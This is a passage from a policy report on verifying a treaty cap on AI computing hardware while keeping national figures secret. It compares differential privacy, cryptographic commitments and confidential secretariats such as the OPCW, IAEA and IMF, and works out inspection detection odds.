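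The handbook also requires offices to keep the values of p and k secret. If Firm X knows that p is 10 and sees the total in the first row, it can lower its upper bound on Y's holding from 170,000 to 170,000 / 1.1, or about 154,500. The parties to a treaty would all know these values because they would have to negotiate them. A statistical office can also leave an unsafe cell blank, but a treaty can't leave unanswered whether a country is complying.

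### Yes-or-no answers, rounding and fewer rounds

The best protection for a compute cap is a yes-or-no answer at a limit that the treaty fixes in advance and rarely changes. The verifier then can't tell whether Country A has 40,000 H100-equivalents of headroom or 400, which matters if declarations could be off by 6%, the error that Dean and Larsen expect auditors to miss. The treaty can allow for this error without extra disclosure by setting the limit for declared totals at 283,000. A country that passed could then be 6% above its declared figure and still be under 300,000.

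A rounded total reveals more than a yes-or-no answer. If Country A rounded to the nearest 50,000, true totals of 290,000 and 310,000 would both round to 300,000, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the country was over the 300,000 cap. Bands that end at the cap, such as 250,001 to 300,000, avoid this, but each boundary in effect adds another yes-or-no question about the total. If a new site added 5,000 to Country A's total and moved it from the band ending at 250,000 into the next one, rivals would know the total to within 5,000.

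Less frequent rounds combine more changes into one figure. A country that adds 5,000 H100-equivalents every month reveals each addition if it opens its total monthly, but only their sum of 60,000 if it opens it yearly. With yearly counts, however, a country could be over the cap for most of a year before the next count. Since a repeated "yes" at the same limit reveals little, the parties could check compliance every two weeks and open totals rarely or never.

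### Adding random noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one contributor can affect what an observer sees. Imagine two versions of Country A that are identical except that one has an extra facility. A method of announcing totals is differentially private, with a parameter called ε (epsilon), if no announcement is more than e^ε times as likely from one version as from the other:

P(announcement, with the facility) ≤ e^ε · P(announcement, without it)

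The same must hold with the two versions swapped. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a rival that initially thought there was a 50% chance the facility existed could be at most 73% sure either way after seeing the announcement.

The standard way to achieve this is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b is also the average size of the error. Adding a facility of 50,000 shifts the distribution by 50,000, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(50,000/b). Keeping that factor to e^ε requires b = 50,000/ε. Hiding a facility of up to 50,000 at ε = 1 therefore takes noise of scale 50,000, which is more than Country A's headroom of 40,000.

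If the true total is a distance d from the cap, the noisy total falls on the wrong side with probability ½ · e^(−d/b):

| ε | Scale of the noise | Country at 260,000 appears over | Country at 310,000 appears under | Rival's belief can rise from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 22% | 41% | 73% |
| 3 | 16,667 | 5% | 27% | 95% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.02% | 7% | 99.995% |

At ε = 1, the check would flag an honest country more than a fifth of the time and pass a cheating one 41% of the time. At ε = 10 it works fairly well, but the privacy guarantee is almost useless. Even the noise in the first row doesn't fully protect Country A's largest site, because hiding 120,000 at ε = 1 would take noise of scale 120,000.

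### Noise over many rounds

Repeated announcements weaken the protection that noise gives. If Country A's total stayed the same and it added fresh noise of scale 50,000 every two weeks, a rival could average a year's 26 announcements and estimate the total with a typical error of about 14,000. Reusing the same noise would prevent this but reveal the exact size of every change in the total. In general, the ε values of successive announcements add up, so 26 rounds at ε = 1 come to ε = 26. Keeping the year's combined ε at 1 under this rule would take noise of scale 1.3 million in each round.

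One better method for repeated releases, the tree method, adds noise to the changes over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds. To find the change over the first 13 rounds, an observer adds the published figures for rounds 1 to 8, rounds 9 to 12 and round 13. A site that opens once affects at most five blocks, so each block needs noise of scale 250,000 instead of 1.3 million. That scale is still most of the cap, and a site that grows in several rounds would need more noise.

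The sparse vector technique suits yes-or-no answers. It adds noise to the cap once and fresh noise to the total in each round, and it announces "under" until the noisy total exceeds the noisy cap. The privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of "under" announcements. But to hide 50,000 at ε = 1, the standard version needs noise of scale 100,000 on the cap and 200,000 on the total, far more than Country A's headroom.

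According to the US standards agency NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully. It works well there because each person has little effect on the result. One person changes a population count by one, so noise of scale 1 is enough at ε = 1, even in a city of a million. A compute cap, by contrast, covers a few enormous contributors, and a single data center can determine whether the total exceeds the cap.

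Noise would also give a cheating country an excuse, since it could blame any failed check on the noise. If Country A drew the noise itself, it could pick a convenient number, so the parties would have to generate the noise together. JASON notes that a system has to add the noise inside the secure computation, or whoever adds it will see the true figures.

Noise could still be useful for statistics that don't decide whether anyone has broken the rules. If the parties wanted to publish a worldwide total of 40 million H100-equivalents, noise of scale 50,000 would typically change it by about 0.1%. They would still have to agree on a limit for total privacy loss, ε, and count every release against it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, NIST, 2025) could help them judge whether a supplier's software gives the promised protection.

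## Cryptographic totals compared with a confidential international secretariat

States already send international offices figures that they want to keep from the public and often from each other. A compute treaty could work the same way. Country A would send its four facility figures to a secretariat, a permanent staff that works for all the member states. The staff would add them up, compare the total with 300,000 and announce only whether the country had kept to the cap. This takes a spreadsheet instead of commitments and range proofs, but the staff see all four figures. The existing offices that collect figures on chemicals, nuclear material and currency reserves give some idea of how well this works.

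### Chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has 193 member states. Many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses, so members must declare what they make and trade. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that the data come from companies, universities and government bodies, and that each year's figures are due within 90 days of the end of the year. The declarations include aggregate national data, which the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes as the yearly amount of each listed chemical that a country imported and exported, broken down by trading partner. Members also declare individual plants, and OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries at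 the end of 2024.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires each job description to specify which confidential data the employee may see. Secrecy agreements cover employees until five years after they leave, and a state gets 30 days' notice before anyone new gains access to its data.

However, these rules don't keep the figures from other members. The annex requires the office to routinely send them annual declarations so that they can judge compliance. The OPCW's *Information and Confidentiality* (2019) adds that a state can't prevent this by marking its data as confidential. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), the office used its electronic system to send redacted declarations to 35 states twice a year. A compute treaty that copied these rules would give Country A's rivals at least part of its site list.

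The public sees much less, mostly world totals and counts of inspections. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons, but the OPCW's annual report names only seven because the eighth asked not to be named.

The office is also a target. On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped an operation against it by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* reports that the Dutch caught four alleged agents with specialist hacking equipment near the headquarters. Russia was a member of the organization at the time. According to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018), its foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies". The host country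 stopped this attack, so a secretariat for a compute treaty would need a host with good counterintelligence as well as a neutral foreign policy.

Attempts continued after 2018, and in 2024 the OPCW recorded many phishing and malware attacks, some aimed specifically at its staff. Member states mishandled confidential information 10 times that year, down from 25 the year before. The treaty provides a commission to settle disputes over breaches, but OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had used it since 1997. That is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a state may never find out that a spy has copied its data.

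### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make weapons. These states must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Inspectors compare these accounts with measurements and surveillance at the sites. The agency publishes its conclusions about each country's compliance but not the country's accounts.

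In 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency said that hackers had taken experts' contact details from an old server. Its confidential reports on Iran also leak, regularly reaching journalists the same day it sends them to member governments. Those governments are a likely source of the leaks, so an office that sends its findings to dozens of governments can't guarantee secrecy, however careful its own staff are.

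Baker thinks concerns about secrecy need not prevent a treaty on AI chips, because states have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all have revealed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But compute figures would be much more useful to commercial competitors than the locations of missile bases are.

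The IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Baker found no known major failures under the stronger system that followed. National intelligence agencies give the IAEA tips about suspicious sites, and its inspectors investigate. Cryptographic proofs can't do this work, so a compute treaty that relied on cryptography for its totals would still need an office to receive and investigate tips.

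### Currency reserves

The arrangement closest to a secret total is the International Monetary Fund (IMF) survey of the currencies in which countries hold their reserves. Each quarter, 149 countries and other institutions send in figures (Kwende and Nephew, 2025, *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF’s COFER Data*). Only four IMF employees can see them, according to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and other IMF departments receive only totals. In 2015 the IMF stopped publishing separate figures for advanced and emerging economies because they could have revealed individual countries' holdings.

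The staff also hide the effect of a country joining or leaving, so that the world total doesn't change suddenly. Suppose a large holder that keeps 90% of its reserves in dollars stops reporting, and similar countries average 60%. The staff go on using 90% for four quarters. After that, each quarter's estimate is four fifths of the previous one plus one fifth of the similar countries' average, which gives 84%, then 79%, then 75%.

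A secretariat could hide Firm Z's departure from the joint cap in the same way. It could keep publishing a total near 260,000 for a while, even though the remaining firms held 200,000, and privately check the real total against the cap. But the public would have to trust the staff about that check, whereas anyone can verify a range proof.

In March 2024 the IMF said that intruders had accessed 11 of its email accounts and that it had found no sign of further compromise. The survey shows that states will trust a small team with sensitive data, but it is weak evidence that they would report honestly under a cap, because participation is voluntary for most countries and a country gains little by misreporting the currencies it holds.

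### The two approaches side by side

| Question | Secretariat that reads the figures | Commitments and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Who could leak, and how much? | Anyone with access, including everything they can read | The declarer or, with MPC, enough colluding computing parties |
| Do implausible figures get noticed? | Often, because staff can compare and ask | Only if they fall outside a set range |
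| Can a state correct an error? | Yes, by sending an amendment | Yes, but nobody sees how large the change is |
| Can inspectors follow up? | Yes, with the declared figure in hand | Yes, after the state opens that site's commitment |
| What costs the most to run? | Inspectors, staff and secure buildings | Inspectors and software audits |
| Can a minister understand it? | Easily | Only with help |
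| What happens when a state leaves? | The office still has its figures | The state takes its figures with it |

Both approaches need inspectors, who would probably account for most of the running cost. In 2024 the OPCW spent an average of 8.3 inspector-days on each visit to an ordinary chemical plant. At that rate, visiting two of Country A's sites every two weeks would take about 430 inspector-days a year, or two full-time inspectors. A secretariat would also have to pay for secure buildings. The OPCW reviewed its security after an intrusion at its headquarters in 2021, and at the end of 2024 it still needed 6 million euros for the remaining work. Commitments don't need this protection once they are public, but each state still has to guard its own random numbers.

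A minister can easily understand that four people in an office will see a figure. A cryptographic commitment is harder to explain, so the minister would have to rely on advisers. But these can be the minister's own cryptographers, who can read the protocol and write their own software for it, though they can't check whether a foreign employee of the secretariat also works for a rival.

### What staff can do with readable figures

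People who read declarations find mistakes in them. The OPCW compares what exporters and importers declare for the same trade. In one year's declarations, 807 transfers were above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them (70%) didn't match. In some cases the importer left out a shipment that the exporter reported, and in others both reported it but in very different amounts. The share was 71% in the declarations for 2019. Differences in record-keeping seem more likely than widespread cheating to explain the mismatches, because 89 countries were involved and the rate hardly changes.

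Inspectors also find errors on site. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors also traveled to three plants that were not subject to inspection. Under a compute treaty, a typing error inside a commitment would stay hidden unless inspectors visited the site or Country A reported it.

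Staff can also keep asking questions about a declaration. Syria declared its chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013. The office compared that declaration and later ones with its other evidence and spent more than 11 years asking about the gaps (OPCW 2026). It consistently reported that the original declaration was neither accurate nor complete. If Syria had submitted only commitments and a valid proof, the staff would have had no text to question.

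But the questions didn't produce a full answer. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, counted 19 unresolved issues at the end of 2024. The OPCW expected to learn the full extent of the program only after Syria's government fell that December. Reading the figures helped the staff show that something was wrong, but it didn't let them make Syria explain it.

Figures for AI chips should be easier to check than figures for chemicals, since a few companies make most of the chips and each chip can carry a serial number. Errors would therefore be rarer, and having someone read every declaration would help less. It would still help somewhat, because new chips and new definitions of a facility would cause honest confusion every year.

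### What a thief could take

The best argument for cryptography is that the office would hold no readable figures to steal. If the agents in The Hague had broken into a server holding only Pedersen commitments, they would have learned nothing about the committed numbers. A thief who copies a secretariat's readable file on Country A gets all four figures, plus those from every earlier round. The leak can't be undone, and a treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would offer no compensation, because that convention's confidentiality annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff.

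The largest sites are already visible from space, so a thief would learn less from a secretariat's records than it seems, though this matters less for small or military sites. Cryptography also has a hidden risk, since a flaw in the proof software could let a false total pass unnoticed. Inspections can reduce that risk.

The difference matters most to a state that leaves the treaty. The secretariat's staff would still know what they had read, and former employees' secrecy agreements would expire after five years if the treaty copied the OPCW's contracts. With cryptographic commitments, the state would leave behind values that nobody else can open.

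*A Decentralized and Encrypted National Gun Registry*, by Kamara, Moataz and colleagues, describes a system that gives each participant a similar right. Each US county keeps its gun records in an encrypted database, a local official holds the key, and the county can withdraw its data at any time. If the official goes offline, authorized users can still search the records for a limited period, after which the data become inaccessible. In tests with 400 million records, finding the right county took 0.3 seconds and retrieving 100 matching records took at most a minute.

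In a compute treaty, this right would also help a state that cheats, since Country A could withdraw as soon as inspectors chose a site where it had reported a false figure. The treaty would need a notice period, perhaps six months, during which the departing state still had to open its commitments and admit inspectors. The state could still refuse, and other states would then have to treat the refusal as an admission of cheating.

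### The secretariat as one computing party

For a joint cap, a secretariat could hold one share of each figure in an MPC protocol. Spies who broke into the secretariat would then learn nothing unless they also had enough other shares to exceed the collusion threshold. The secretariat could also run the public website for messages and send the inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which a data center verified by both sides runs privacy-preserving computations. A secretariat could host that data center on neutral ground.

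The secretariat's staff would then be unable to spot odd figures, but the computation could show them selected problems. For example, it could run a cross-check like Estonia's on chip sales and purchases and reveal only the mismatches. The OPCW's experience is a warning, because if 70% of the entries failed to match, the staff would see most of the data and little secrecy would remain. The parties could ignore small differences, or run the comparison for a year without consequences while they fixed their record-keeping.

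*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a jointly governed secretariat for an agreement between the United States and China on large training runs. The secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would ask for managed access, a visit with agreed limits on what inspectors may see. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach. The design doesn't depend on MPC, but an office with these powers could act on a failed computation, which the computing parties could not do alone.

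### Opening commitments only in a dispute

Where each state has its own cap, Country A could give the secretariat its four commitments and its range proof without disclosing the figures. In ordinary rounds, the staff would only check the proof. If a rival presented satellite images suggesting that sites 1 and 2 together held 250,000 H100-equivalents, the staff could ask Country A to open the product of the two sites' commitments. That would reveal the declared sum, 200,000, but neither site's figure. If this didn't settle the matter, inspectors could visit. The parties would have to limit such requests, since overlapping sums can reveal a single site's figure.

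This depends on Country A being willing to open its commitments. Country A could avoid this by splitting each figure and its randomness into two pieces, giving one to the secretariat and one to a panel of judges. Each could check its piece against a published commitment, as the three firms do. The two bodies could then open a figure together without Country A's consent, and a thief would need to steal from both.

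The drawback is that Country A could no longer take its figures with it if it left. States therefore have to choose between keeping control of their secrets and guaranteeing that a dispute can be settled. Rivals with military sites would probably insist on control and accept that a refusal to reveal their figures counts as a violation. Companies under a national regulator might accept the split, because a court could punish either body for misusing its piece.

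### The odds of catching a false figure

Random visits tie the commitments to real chips. Suppose one of Country A's four figures is false and inspectors visit two sites. They can choose six different pairs of sites, and three of those pairs include the false one, so the chance of a visit to it is one half. In general, if f of N figures are false and inspectors visit n sites at random, the chance that they visit at least one false one is

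1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N.

| Sites | False figures | Sites visited | Chance of visiting a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 83% |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 41% |

These are the odds that inspectors visit a site with a false count. If they recognize a false count only 80% of the time, the one-half chance of catching it falls to 40%. A cheat does best to falsify the count at only one site, unless the error there would be so large that inspectors could hardly miss it. If 50,000 hidden chips were spread evenly over all four sites, every visit would be to a site with a false count, but the error at the largest site would be only about 10% of the chips there.

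Repeated rounds quickly raise the chance that inspectors visit the site with the false figure. If the figure stays in place and inspectors draw two sites afresh each round, the chance reaches 94% within four rounds. In a country with 200 sites, one of them false, ten visits every two weeks would give a 74% chance of visiting the false site within a year. This would take about 2,200 inspector-days, roughly what the OPCW used for industry inspections worldwide in 2024. The OPCW visited only about 3% of ordinary chemical plants that year. If it drew plants independently each year at that rate, a given plant's chance of a visit would take 22 years to reach 50%.

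Country A and the secretariat should choose the sites jointly. If Country A controlled the draw, it could warn a site in advance. If the secretariat controlled it, a rival with influence over the secretariat could steer inspectors to the sites it most wanted to see. The two can instead number the six pairs from 0 to 5 and each commit to a secret number. If Country A then reveals 4 and the secretariat reveals 5, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6, so the inspectors visit pair 3. Neither can predict the result as long as the other picks at random. Whoever reveals last can still refuse after seeing the answer, so the treaty should treat a refusal by Country A as a failed inspection. If the secretariat refuses, Country A should be able to demand that another body replace it in the draw.

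The number of visits is a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

The same tradeoff exists here. When only one figure is false, the chance of catching it equals the share of sites that inspectors visit, which is also the share of figures they see. Two visits to Country A give inspectors a one-half chance of catching the lie and show them half of its figures. After four rounds, there is a 94% chance that they have visited any given site at least once. Commitments therefore spread the disclosure over time and limit it to a few people, but a country that wants convincing inspections can't keep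 its figures from the inspectors for long.

The OPCW's rules suggest a way to limit the damage. They allow sensitive documents that inspectors need at a site to be kept locked up there. Inspectors could count the chips, check the count against the opened commitment on a computer that never leaves the building, and report only whether the two matched. A thief who broke into the secretariat would then find a list of the sites that had passed, but not their chip counts.
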